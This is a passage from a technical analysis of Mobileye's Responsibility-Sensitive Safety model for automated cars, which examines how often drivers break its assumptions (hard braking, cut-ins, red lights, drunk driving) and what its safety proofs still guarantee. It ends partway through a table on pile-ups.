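De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that a braking car's speed falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, which makes its peak deceleration about 1.57 times the average. The once-in-100-hours braking event then peaks at about 5.3 m/s², well below the 8 m/s² that Reimann and colleagues use as the limit for the front car.

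Extending the curve to 8 m/s² gives a very uncertain estimate of how often the car ahead brakes harder than that. The estimate is about once in 2,800 hours if 8 m/s² is the peak deceleration, but about once in 280,000 hours if it is the average. The average is arguably the better measure for a car that stops completely, because it determines the stopping distance. A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would meet such an event three or four times a day using the peak, or about once a month using the average.

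The estimate of 280,000 hours is hard to believe. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculate from official statistics that German motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. Emergency stops should be more common than severe accidents, since many of them prevent such an accident. The curve probably falls too quickly at the extreme. It is based on about 130 events, and raising the exponent parameter from 0.051 to 0.14, which is within the uncertainty of such a small sample, would reduce the estimate to about 5,000 hours.

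De Gelder and Op den Camp also tried another method, which estimates the distribution by smoothing every recorded event instead of fitting a curve to the extremes. This raised the once-in-100-hours limit from 3.36 to 5.41 m/s², and the higher figure corresponds to a peak of about 8.5 m/s². For the braking a car meets once in 10 hours, the methods give 2.34 and 3.01 m/s², so the evidence supports a rough figure. Braking beyond 8 m/s² could happen anywhere from once in about 100 hours to once in many thousands of hours.

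### Cut-ins

In the same 63 hours, other vehicles cut in ahead of the car 297 times, or 4.7 times an hour. Many of these cut-ins would have broken RSS. If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, a driver who cuts in 30 m ahead leaves a gap of 1.2 seconds. Many people would consider that normal, but RSS requires 50.4 m. The rate of cut-ins that break the proof could therefore be up to 4.7 an hour on roads like these, even if no driver does anything extraordinary.

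Cut-ins by much slower vehicles are more dangerous and less common. The extreme-value method gives one cut-in at less than 81% of the ego vehicle's speed every 10 hours, and one at less than 42% every 100 hours. For an ego vehicle at 90 km/h, these thresholds are 73 km/h and 38 km/h. The formula that UN Regulation 157 originally used for avoidable collisions would require the ego vehicle to avoid a crash if the gap was more than about 3.5 m in the first case and 23 m in the second. Calculating how often a cut-in is unavoidable would require the combined distribution of speeds and gaps, but the extreme-value figures cover only speed.

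The definition of a cut-in also changes the numbers a great deal. Reimann and colleagues compared their own counts with those of two earlier studies that used the same motorway recordings:

| How the researchers defined danger | Cut-ins | Slowing by the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 seconds to a collision at current speeds | 144 | 22 |
| Less than 2 seconds behind the car ahead | 7,219 | 112 |
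| No danger threshold, but narrower definitions of the manoeuvre | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| Closer than the RSS distance | 9,364 | 26,008 |

A cut-in rate for German motorways means little without a definition of a cut-in, since the highest count is 65 times the lowest. Even the count of 9,364 falls to 4,091 if the other car has to end up fully ahead. The first two counts of slowing include only hard braking, while the last includes cars that were just driving more slowly than the one behind.

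### Red lights and wrong-way driving

Counting red-light running requires a recording that shows both the car and the colour of its light. Waymo's cars mostly record the lights on their own approach to a junction. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of signal states were missing or unknown. In the original data, a vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of the nine-second scenes with traffic lights. They considered this rate unrealistically high and found that some of the recorded colours were wrong. In one scene, several cars drove through at speed while their light was recorded as red.

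They corrected the colours by inferring them from vehicle movements and the usual sequence of American traffic lights, which lowered the figure to 2.9%. Taken literally, this would mean one scene with a violation for every five minutes of watching all the approaches to a junction with lights. But the figure counts scenes rather than drivers, and a busy junction has many drivers who could run the light.

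The 2.9% figure is also unreliable as a measure of behaviour, and the real rate could be higher or lower. Yan and colleagues used it to check their corrections. Their method assumes that most vehicles stop at red, so if several cars ran a light together, it might label the light green and miss the violations. It probably also makes errors that overstate the rate, since it got 2% to 4% of signal states wrong in simulated traffic where the true colours were known.

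Deaths are easier to count than violations. *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations* (2024) cites figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, of 1,109 deaths in red-light-running crashes in 2021 and 1,149 in 2022. Nearly half of those killed were people other than the driver who ran the light. The figures show that the assumption that other drivers will yield fails often enough to matter, but they don't show how many red lights drivers run for each death.

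Wrong-way driving is even harder to measure from recordings. Reimann and colleagues left reversing and U-turns out of their formalised motorway scenarios because they assumed that all vehicles behave reasonably. Short recordings also reveal little about the rate. If a car met no wrong-way driver in 63 hours, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such encounters happen less than about once in 21 hours. The true rate is surely far lower, but developers need to know how much lower, because RSS assumes that an oncoming driver will brake, and a confused or drunk driver may not.

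### Alcohol, speeding and distraction

Official crash statistics cover the dangerous driving that short recordings miss. The US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, reports in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2024.

| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the alcohol threshold | 11,904 | 30% |
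| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
| Distraction | about 3,200 | about 8% |

The categories overlap, since a drunk driver can also be speeding. The distraction figure is calculated from NHTSA's statement that such deaths fell by 75, or 2.3%. It is probably too low, because police often cannot tell that a driver was looking at a phone.

These shares of deaths don't show a developer how often the ego vehicle will meet such drivers. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, but those miles include everyone's driving, drunk and sober. A developer would need to know how many of them drunk drivers cover to work out how common drunk driving is.

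Suppose they cover a fraction $q$ of all miles and are involved in fatal crashes $k$ times as often per mile as other drivers. Their share of the drivers in fatal crashes is then

$$s = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}.$$

In 2024 that share was 20%. The figure is equally consistent with drunk drivers covering 1% of miles and being about 25 times as likely as other drivers, per mile, to be in a fatal crash, or covering 5% of miles and being about 5 times as likely. An automated car would meet five times as many drunk drivers in the second case.

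Comparing the share of drivers who speed with the share of traffic deaths that involve speeding can be misleading. Nearly 40% of the drivers that Bogdoll and colleagues analysed in the Waymo data were above the limit, while speeding featured in 29% of American traffic deaths. These figures don't show that speeding is safe, because they count speeding differently. NHTSA counts a crash as speeding-related only if a driver faced a speeding-related charge or the police listed speed as a factor, and a crash involving a car slightly above the limit will often meet neither condition. Leaving slow traffic out of the Waymo figure also raises the share of speeders.

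NHTSA states that a drunk driver's involvement in a crash does not mean that alcohol caused it. NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* reports known test results for only 36% of drivers in fatal crashes, so most of the underlying alcohol values are estimates.

Even so, the figures give a rough idea of the danger to others. In 2024, crashes involving a drunk driver killed 1,858 people in other vehicles. This is about 17 deaths per thirty billion miles, the distance in which Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted no more than one fatal accident. An automated car would avoid some of these crashes, but it would have to avoid nearly all of them to meet that target.

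### What the recordings miss

The weekday drone recordings from which Certad and colleagues took their limits are short and cover the wrong hours for finding drunk drivers. Only 15% of the drunk drivers in fatal American crashes in 2024 crashed between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a weekday. Drunk drivers made up 31% of the drivers in fatal crashes at night and 10% by day. A camera also can't measure blood alcohol, so even a recording made at midnight would show only that a car weaves or reacts late.

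Another problem with drone recordings is that each car is in view only briefly. Of the 99,656 pairs of cars that came too close in the motorway data, only 32,398 had first been at a safe distance for at least 0.6 seconds. Most of the other pairs were already too close when they came into view or became so almost at once, so the recording does not show how the danger arose. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds in this dataset still changed considerably with every recording they added. The 150 hours of data, by their count, are therefore too few to establish how fast Germans normally drive on motorways, let alone how hard they brake once in ten thousand hours.

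Data from a company's fleet can cover far more hours, including nights and bad weather. But sensor errors can look like rule-breaking, as the false tailgaters and wrongly coloured traffic lights show. The rarer the behaviour, the larger the share of apparent cases that are errors. If one driver in 10,000 does something extreme and the sensors wrongly report it for one in 1,000, about ten out of every eleven reports will be false. Because the extreme cases determine the limit, someone has to check each of them individually.

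Other drivers may also behave differently near a car with sensors on its roof. Some will keep their distance, while others may cut in because they expect it to give way. Waymo's recordings do not include the same drivers near an ordinary car, so they cannot show which reaction is more common.

The rates also depend on how the ego vehicle drives. Oboril and colleagues warn that their probabilities come from human drivers and that an automated vehicle may create more or fewer dangerous situations. The drivers who experienced 4.7 cut-ins an hour chose their own following distances. A car that always leaves 50 m at 90 km/h could well experience more, because cut-ins are more common when the gap is long.

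## What happens to the proof when a driver is drunk, erratic or breaks the rules?

An ego vehicle that follows 50.4 m behind another car at 90 km/h provably won't hit that car, as long as the driver ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If that driver brakes at 10 m/s², the proof no longer applies, but the ego vehicle may still avoid a crash, depending on how hard it brakes after its response time of 0.3 seconds.

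| Ego vehicle's braking | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Crash at 7.9 m/s (28 km/h) | Crash at 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² | Stops 19 m short | Crash at 11.9 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | Stops 33 m short | Stops 2 m short |

In half of these cases the ego vehicle stops in time, because it brakes harder than the proof assumes. It has less of this extra braking on a wet road, where it may not reach 8 m/s², although the front car will brake less hard too. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes safety margins that adapt to the scene. It draws on Koopman and colleagues to argue that braking values fixed at the design stage become either unsafe or overly conservative when conditions change.

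Simulations of junctions gave similar results. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) derived an RSS condition under which the ego vehicle can always avoid a collision by braking as hard as possible, then simulated 2,916 starting situations while varying the other vehicle's behaviour. None of the 2,296 situations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not meet it, 62 were also safe, and the other 558 led to a collision for at least some behaviour of the other vehicle. The number of simulations that ended in a collision varied greatly among those 558 situations.

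Erratic driving does not necessarily break RSS's assumptions. RSS has no category for drunk or distracted drivers, and its assumptions concern only how their cars move. If a drunk driver ahead brakes and releases at random, but never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof still holds, because the gap is long enough even if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² all the way to a stop. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that works through the common types of American crash, says the advantage of worst-case reasoning is that the ego vehicle doesn't have to guess what other drivers intend. But the guide overstates the guarantee when it says it "applies regardless of the action of other road users", since it covers only actions inside the behaviour envelope.

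### The duty to evade

RSS requires the ego vehicle to adjust its driving even when someone else is at fault. Weast presents the fifth common-sense rule, which is to avoid accidents without causing others, as the one that helps when other road users behave outside the assumed limits.

To apply the rule, the ego vehicle first has to predict what the offender will do next. RSS uses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a naive prediction, in which the other road user simply keeps its present acceleration. If its speed is $v_0$ and its acceleration $a_0$, and it is slowing down, the prediction is that it will stop after a time

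$$\tau = -\frac{v_0}{a_0}$$

and then stay still. If it is not slowing down, it keeps the same acceleration indefinitely. RSS makes this prediction separately for lengthwise and sideways movement, so a car that drifts towards the next lane at a steady 0.5 m/s will, according to the prediction, go on drifting at 0.5 m/s.

An evasive manoeuvre is a planned movement that avoids the offender if the naive prediction is right, and that ends the danger. It is legal if it respects the ego vehicle's ordinary duties towards everyone else when it begins, and stays within fixed limits on acceleration and braking throughout. The braking limit is $b_{\text{front}}$, here 8 m/s², the same limit that a driver behind the ego vehicle relies on. If the other road user has failed to respond properly and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the ego vehicle must perform one.

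This changes the assessment of the first crash in the table. When the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the naive prediction is that it will keep braking at that rate and stop after about 31 m. The ego vehicle can avoid hitting it by braking at about 4.4 m/s², well within the limit, so RSS requires it to do that. An ego vehicle that braked at only 4 m/s² and hit the front car at 7.9 m/s would itself have broken the rules, even though the safe-distance formula required no more than 4 m/s².

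Mobileye's guide describes the duty more mildly, as a "minimal evasive effort". In its example, the ego vehicle brakes moderately after another car cuts in too close, so that the dangerous situation does not last. Moderate braking is often enough, but the formal definition requires whatever legal manoeuvre would work, so a developer who followed only the guide could build a car that brakes too gently.

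### Why no proof covers evasion

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the ordinary rules, there are still no collisions after the duty to evade is added, because a legal manoeuvre never conflicts with those rules. They do not prove that evasion succeeds when somebody breaks the rules.

A legal evasive manoeuvre may not exist, because the offender is too close or a third vehicle occupies the only escape route. The duty to evade then lapses. By definition, an evasive manoeuvre must avoid the collision completely, so braking that would only cut the impact speed from 14 m/s to 4 m/s does not count. RSS therefore does not require the ego vehicle to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent, unless one of the ordinary rules already requires braking.

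Any sensible developer would make the car brake anyway, and regulators expect it. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that UN Regulation 157 uses driver models to sort scenarios into preventable ones, where the automated system must avoid the accident, and unpreventable ones, where it can only reduce the severity.

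Evasion can also fail because the naive prediction is wrong, which is most likely with an erratic driver. Suppose a drunk driver in the lane to the right of the ego vehicle weaves half a metre to each side of the lane's centre, completing a full cycle every six seconds. As the drunk driver's car crosses the centre on its way right, it is moving sideways at about 0.5 m/s. The naive prediction puts it 1.6 m further to the right three seconds later, safely away from the ego vehicle, but by then it will be back at the centre and moving left.

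The ego vehicle can repeat the prediction many times a second, so it will detect the change of direction soon after it happens, but this helps only if there is still time to react. A model that allowed for any sideways movement would avoid the error but bring back the problem of the boxed-in car.

### Five broken assumptions

How much protection is left depends on what the other driver does.

| Behaviour of the other driver | Broken assumption | What RSS still requires of the ego vehicle | What remains proved |
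|---|---|---|---|
| Braking too hard | The front car brakes no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$ | Brake at $b_{\text{ego}}$ or harder, and evade if possible | Nothing about the front car until the gap is safe again |
| Running a red light | Drivers without priority stop before the junction | Brake if there is room; otherwise evade if possible | No collision if the ego vehicle can stop short with ordinary braking |
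| Driving the wrong way | The oncoming driver brakes to a stop | Brake to a stop, and evade if possible | Nothing about the oncoming car |
| Cutting in recklessly | Drivers do not enter the lane inside the safe distance | Evade if possible | Nothing about that car until the gap is safe again |
| Speeding up from behind | The driver behind keeps a safe distance | Brake no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$, and evade if possible | The ego vehicle will not hit the car ahead |

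In every row, the pairwise proofs about other vehicles that follow the rules also still hold. The proof about the offender applies again as soon as the situation stops being dangerous, whatever happened before, because each stretch of the induction only needs to start from a safe situation.

### Red lights and right of way

Under the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", a driver with a green light must still brake for a car already in the way if there is room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore reject the simpler rule that a driver who enters on red is to blame for any crash.

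Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a green light at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a car on the cross street fails to stop. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for the response time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs

$$14 \times 0.3 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 16.5 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The RSS calculation is more cautious. It allows for the ego vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² during the response time and then braking at only 4 m/s², which takes about 31 m.

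These two distances separate three outcomes. If the ego vehicle is more than 31 m from the other car's path, ordinary braking is enough, RSS requires it, and the proof covers it. Between 16.5 m and 31 m, the ego vehicle may have to brake harder than the ordinary rules require. Those rules let it drive normally, because until that moment it was allowed to assume that the other car would stop. Only the duty to evade makes it brake. Closer than 16.5 m, it cannot stop, and it avoids a collision only if it can steer clear or the other car passes first.

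A driver who runs the light at a steady speed is easier to deal with than one who hesitates. With the same values, a car travelling at 14 m/s can no longer stop in time once it is 31 m from the junction, which it reaches 2.2 seconds later. An ego vehicle with a clear view that is due to arrive at the same moment and speed is also about 31 m away, and can still brake gently. If the other driver instead slows to 5 m/s, as if to stop, and then rolls through, RSS assumes the car may still stop until it is 5.5 m from the junction, 1.1 seconds before it enters. The ego vehicle is then about 15 m away, and even if it brakes at 8 m/s² it will still be doing 4 m/s when it reaches the other car's path. The naive prediction would have been no help a moment earlier, while the car was slowing down, because it would have been that the car would stop.

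The rule can also put all the blame for a crash on the driver with priority. This happens when the car that ran the light was nearer to the junction and the driver with the green light had room to brake, because RSS then places no further duty on the car that ran the light. Mobileye acknowledges that most people would blame both drivers, but argues that the model is meant to judge the automated car and should never clear it where a human judge would find fault. The rule is reasonable for an automated car with a green light, but it is a poor way to divide liability between two human drivers.

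### Driving the wrong way

When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS assumes that the driver on the wrong side will brake harder than the one on the correct side, but a drunk driver may not brake at all.

In the earlier example of two cars meeting at 15 m/s each, the safe distance was 70 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the other driver does nothing, they collide after about 2.7 seconds. The ego vehicle has slowed to about 6 m/s by then, so the closing speed is 21 m/s (76 km/h). Braking at 8 m/s² stops the ego vehicle before the other car arrives, but the other car still hits it at 15 m/s (54 km/h), so braking harder cannot prevent the crash.

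The only real escape is to steer, and whether that is legal depends on the limit for sideways acceleration. Moving 3 m sideways and straightening up takes about 3.5 seconds at 1 m/s², which is too long. At 3 m/s² it takes 2 seconds, which is just quick enough if there is a shoulder or an empty lane. A limit chosen to keep ordinary lane changes gentle could therefore rule out the swerve that would save the passengers.

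According to Mobileye, blame for a head-on crash depends on how far away the other car was when it crossed into the lane. A driver who drifts or overtakes into the path of a car that is already too close is responsible. If the driver crosses at a safe distance and then neither car brakes, both are responsible. An ego vehicle that brakes properly would not be blamed in either case, but it would still be in a head-on collision.

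### Cutting in

When a driver moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it, the sideways distance between them becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. An ego vehicle that is driving straight is already not moving sideways, so the basic rules require nothing more of it. Only the duty to evade requires it to slow down.

Most cut-ins are easy to survive. If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h and the other driver moves in 30 m ahead, the ego vehicle is about 20 m short of its safe distance. When it brakes at a moderate 2 m/s², the gap widens and the safe distance shrinks. Both reach about 32 m 1.8 seconds after the cut-in, and the proof applies again. If the other driver slams on the brakes during those 1.8 seconds, the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash by braking equally hard. At equal speeds, that works for any gap longer than 7.5 m, the distance the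 ego vehicle covers before it reacts.

The timing of the reaction matters more when the other car is slow or very close. In simulations for *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), a reference driver based on RSS braked only once both the lengthwise and sideways margins were violated. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* criticises this all-or-nothing reaction, which RSS shares with the driver models in Regulation 157. Careful human drivers often ease off when they suspect somebody is about to cut in, and the comparison found that such anticipation does much to reduce the number of unpreventable scenarios. Mattas and colleagues also cite a study of 200 cut-ins in Shanghai in which drivers foresaw the danger and acted early. RSS allows an ego vehicle to slow down early but does not require it.

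*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in 108 cut-ins. In 82 of them the initial gap was under 2 m, and in two the vehicles already overlapped lengthwise. Autoware avoided a collision every time, and only two runs required braking of more than 2 m/s², the hardest being 4.88 m/s². At normal traffic speeds, a gap of under 2 m is far too short for RSS unless the other vehicle is pulling away, though the study did not test RSS itself. However, 108 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of almost 3%, which would be intolerable because cut-ins happen several times an hour.

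### A speeding car from behind

The ego vehicle's ordinary duty towards a driver behind is to brake no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues decided against also requiring a car to speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead at once. Resolving such conflicts would require analysing all the vehicles together, which takes more computing power and a different kind of proof.

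The duty to evade partly fills this gap, since a legal evasive manoeuvre may involve accelerating or changing lanes. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a driver approaches from behind at 40 m/s (144 km/h), the usual values imply that the driver should start to respond 179 m away, which leaves about 12 seconds before contact. The ego vehicle has much more warning than in the other cases if its sensors can detect a car that far back. Speeding up is impractical because, at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle would need 7.5 seconds to match the other car's speed and would then be doing 144 km/h itself. A lane change is better if the next lane is free.

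If the ego vehicle stays in its lane and the other driver never brakes, they crash, and the ego vehicle is not responsible under RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps someone by departing from its proper response. For example, the ego vehicle might move slightly too close to the car ahead to give a speeding driver room to swerve past. If nobody is hurt, most people would call that good driving, but it would breach RSS.

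The driver behind is best placed to prevent the crash, and *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes building RSS into cars that people drive themselves. The system would brake automatically to keep a human driver within the RSS rules. Drivers would then break the model's assumptions less often, but they could switch the system off, and someone who wants to drive at 144 km/h is more likely than most to do so. The paper says that drivers who switch it off expose themselves to a higher risk of accidents, but they would also expose the people in front of them.

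### Simulated tests with reckless road users

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that correct behaviour under RSS can end in a collision. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for the most likely ways a simulated car can fail. Here the car approached a crosswalk while a pedestrian crossed. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following algorithm, drove the car, and the search program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensor errors. The program lost many points if a run ended without a collision and a few for every unlikely action, so it learned to cause collisions with fairly ordinary behaviour. The researchers used RSS only to grade the car's behaviour as proper or improper at each time step, not to control the car.

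In one collision, the pedestrian walked into the front corner of the car. The sideways distance was unsafe from the start, but the lengthwise distance became unsafe only when the pedestrian was already close. The car braked hard and behaved properly at every step. In another, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. Because the danger came from the side, the car was required only to avoid moving sideways, and it complied.

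Collisions of this kind were the most common result when the researchers sampled 1,000 runs from the trained program. They considered these collisions unhelpful to engineers, since the car could not have been expected to behave differently, and changed the scoring to count only collisions that followed improper behaviour by the car. The program then found more useful failures, such as a run in which sensor errors kept the car from braking for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

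These collisions don't contradict the RSS proof, because the pedestrian did not stop as RSS assumes. They also don't show how often such collisions would happen, because the program was searching for them. The car might have been at fault under the full RSS model. Corso and colleagues graded its behaviour as "proper" using only the basic rules on lengthwise and sideways distance. They left out the duty to evade and the rules on priority, which would favour the pedestrian at many crosswalks.

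*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) reports a larger test on a simulated three-lane highway. Two other cars manoeuvred at random around an ego vehicle with simulated cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor). In 594 of 1,000 ten-second runs, the ego vehicle collided or came too close to another car. It had kept to RSS in 384 of those, or 65%. When an optimiser searched for the worst cases instead, 980 runs ended that way, and the ego vehicle had kept to RSS in 406 of them.

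Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that they chose their values for demonstration and that these may not be realistic. The values assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The derivation of the safe-distance formula can fail in this case, and for two cars at 90 km/h the formula gives a safe distance of zero. An ego vehicle could therefore drive almost bumper to bumper without breaking the safe-distance rule. With realistic values, many of the 384 runs would probably count as violations, so the result does not show that RSS fails to prevent two thirds of collisions.

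*ScenePilot* (2026), a more recent work on adversarial testing, trains a program to create traffic scenarios that a car could physically survive but that its driving software does not. Standard RSS distances are deliberately conservative, which makes them a poor guide to what is survivable, so *ScenePilot* replaces them with distances calculated at the physical limits of braking and steering. That makes sense for finding software faults, but it does not test the duty to evade, which Corso's and Hekmatnejad's teams did not test either. A proper test would need a car that searches for legal evasive manoeuvres, and other drivers who change course after it has committed to one.

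## Do the assumptions hold when several vehicles interact?

RSS checks the ego vehicle against each other road user separately, as if the rest of the traffic were absent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a "star-shape" calculation because lines from the ego vehicle to all the others form a star. With 20 vehicles nearby, it requires only 20 checks, while a joint analysis would have to consider every combination of what the 20 might do.

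Each check produces a limit on the ego vehicle's movement, and the ego vehicle obeys the strictest. Suppose the car ahead has been too close for one second, so the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. Another car has just merged too close in front, so the ego vehicle is still within its response time for that car and only has to keep its acceleration below 2 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both limits.

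### Why the limits do not conflict

Cars ahead impose only a minimum amount of braking, so an ego vehicle that meets the strictest minimum meets them all. A car behind imposes a maximum, $b_{\text{front}}$. With the values used so far, the minimum is 4 m/s² and the maximum is 8 m/s², so any rate in between satisfies both limits. The sideways limits are also compatible, because the ego vehicle must only avoid drifting towards a neighbour on either side, which it can do by driving straight.

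This compatibility depends on the choice of duties, which is why RSS does not also require a car to speed up for a fast follower. It also depends on the parameter values. In the highway simulations by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the front car's braking limit, $b_{\text{front}}$, was 2.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle's required braking, $b_{\text{ego}}$, was 4 m/s². An ego vehicle too close to both the car ahead and the car behind would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the car ahead and 2.5 m/s² or less for the car behind. RSS is free of contradictions only if $b_{\text{ego}}$ is no larger than $b_{\text{front}}$.

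*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates the rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road, but leaves open whether all the cars can follow them at once. This version is harder than the original because each car observes the others with a delay. Two cars may then disagree about when a situation became dangerous, and it is no longer obvious that every crash has a responsible party. Roohi and colleagues examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express these problems. Strauss and Mitsch later used a theorem prover, but their proof covers two cars. Extending the result from pairs to whole traffic therefore still depends on an argument made by hand, which is simple enough to trust if every car sees the others perfectly, but less so otherwise.

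### Routes that cross

Where roads merge or cross, "straight ahead" means different things on different routes, which can place conflicting demands on a car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a stretch of road that two routes share, with one neighbour on each route. For the first neighbour, the car should carry straight on along the first route, but for the second it should stay in the centre of the second route, which bends away, and it can't do both.

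RSS resolves the conflict by defining each vehicle's duties relative to its own route. In the example, the ego vehicle's duty towards one neighbour becomes braking along its route, which it can do without drifting towards the other. If the ego vehicle can't tell which route another car will take, it must satisfy the limits for every possible route.

In a car park, which has no routes, the proper response is to brake while staying close to the arc the car is already following. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose not to have the car move away from any vehicle that is too close, because with two such vehicles it could have to move in opposite directions.

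### The tailgater

RSS avoids conflicts partly by requiring the ego vehicle to do little for the driver behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and another car is following 10 m behind at the same speed. The following driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle starts to brake, and then brakes at 7.5 m/s².

If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 1 m by the time the following driver reacts, and the follower hits the ego vehicle at 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is still 5.5 m when the following driver reacts, and the follower misses it by 36 cm. Braking harder than about 4.1 m/s² ends in a collision.

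The near miss happens while both cars are still travelling at about 12 m/s. They stop 9 m apart, so the safe-distance formula would miss the danger here because of the flaw that Koopman and colleagues found in it.

Both rates comply with RSS, which does not require the ego vehicle to consider the danger from behind when choosing between them. The choice is harder if the car ahead also exceeds its limit. Suppose that car is 50.4 m ahead and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.3 seconds before braking.

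| How the ego vehicle brakes | Result with the car ahead | Result with the tailgater |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² throughout | Crash at 5.6 m/s | Miss by 36 cm |
| 4.22 m/s² throughout | Stops just short | Crash at 2.4 m/s |
| 8 m/s² throughout | Stops well short | Crash at 12 m/s |
| 4 m/s² for 3.2 seconds, then 5.1 m/s² | Stops just short | Miss by 36 cm |

In the last option, the ego vehicle avoids both crashes by waiting until the tailgater has slowed to the same speed before braking harder. RSS rules out the first option, because the ego vehicle has a duty to evade the car ahead, but it accepts any of the other three. Only a calculation that included all three cars would single out the last, and it would need the tailgater's reaction time, which the ego vehicle can only guess. Because the margin is 36 cm, that guess would have to be accurate.

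*Vision Zero*, a later paper by the creators of RSS, extends the definition of safe distance from braking at a constant rate to any agreed pattern of braking. A developer could choose a pattern that starts gently for the sake of traffic behind, but the ego vehicle would then have to follow at a greater distance. For example, braking at 2 m/s² for the first 1.5 seconds would add about 18 m to the 50.4 m gap.

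Other researchers include the car behind directly. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) criticises a test of automatic emergency braking for checking only whether the car avoided hitting something in front, and considers what distance a human driver behind would need. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperating automated cars, penalises a car when its time to collision with the nearest vehicle in front or behind is short. This favours braking at 4 m/s² over 8 m/s² when the gentler braking is enough to avoid the car ahead. However, the penalty only discourages dangerous driving, so it does not prove that the car is safe.

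### Blocked escapes and hidden obstacles

When somebody else breaks the rules, RSS requires a planned evasive manoeuvre that does not endanger third parties. In Weast's example, boxes fall off a truck, and the ego vehicle should change lanes if it can do so without causing a new crash.

In busy traffic, the ego vehicle often can't change lanes while keeping the distances RSS requires. At 90 km/h, it needs 50.4 m in front of it and 50.4 m behind it in the new lane, so with its own length of 5 m it needs an opening of about 106 m. If the cars in that lane keep exactly the distance RSS requires, every opening is less than half that long.

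A further difficulty is that RSS checks a manoeuvre against the ego vehicle's duties to third vehicles only when the manoeuvre begins, but those duties continue throughout it. The ego vehicle could start moving left because its lateral distance from the car in the left lane is still safe. When that distance becomes unsafe, the ego vehicle must stop moving left, and it may then be halfway across the lane line with the boxes still in front of it.

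A leader that swerves creates a similar problem. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at 50.4 m when the leader swerves to avoid a stopped car 10 m in front of it. The ego vehicle now has about 65 m to stop. It can do this by braking at 5.4 m/s², which is easy on a dry road. But if the tailgater from the earlier example is behind, it will hit the ego vehicle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) extends the following rule to leaders that may swerve. For three cars in a row, it calculates the distance the last car needs to brake safely behind the first, allowing for two response times, then subtracts the distance the middle car must keep. Induction extends the result to a line of any length. The proof requires every vehicle in the line to keep its distance, so it would still not cover the leader in the example, which is 10 m from a stopped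 car.

### Pile-ups

If every driver in a line keeps a safe distance and nobody brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proofs for each pair of vehicles together rule out a pile-up. This holds for a line of any length, because each gap allows for the reaction delay of the driver behind it. A pile-up becomes possible when the gaps are even slightly too short.

*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that the first driver behind a braking car may stop in time, but the delays add up and make collisions further back more likely. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m apart, and the lead car brakes at a moderate 4 m/s². If each driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake, each covers 37.5 m before braking and so has 7.5 m less in which to brake than the driver ahead.

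| Position in the line | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
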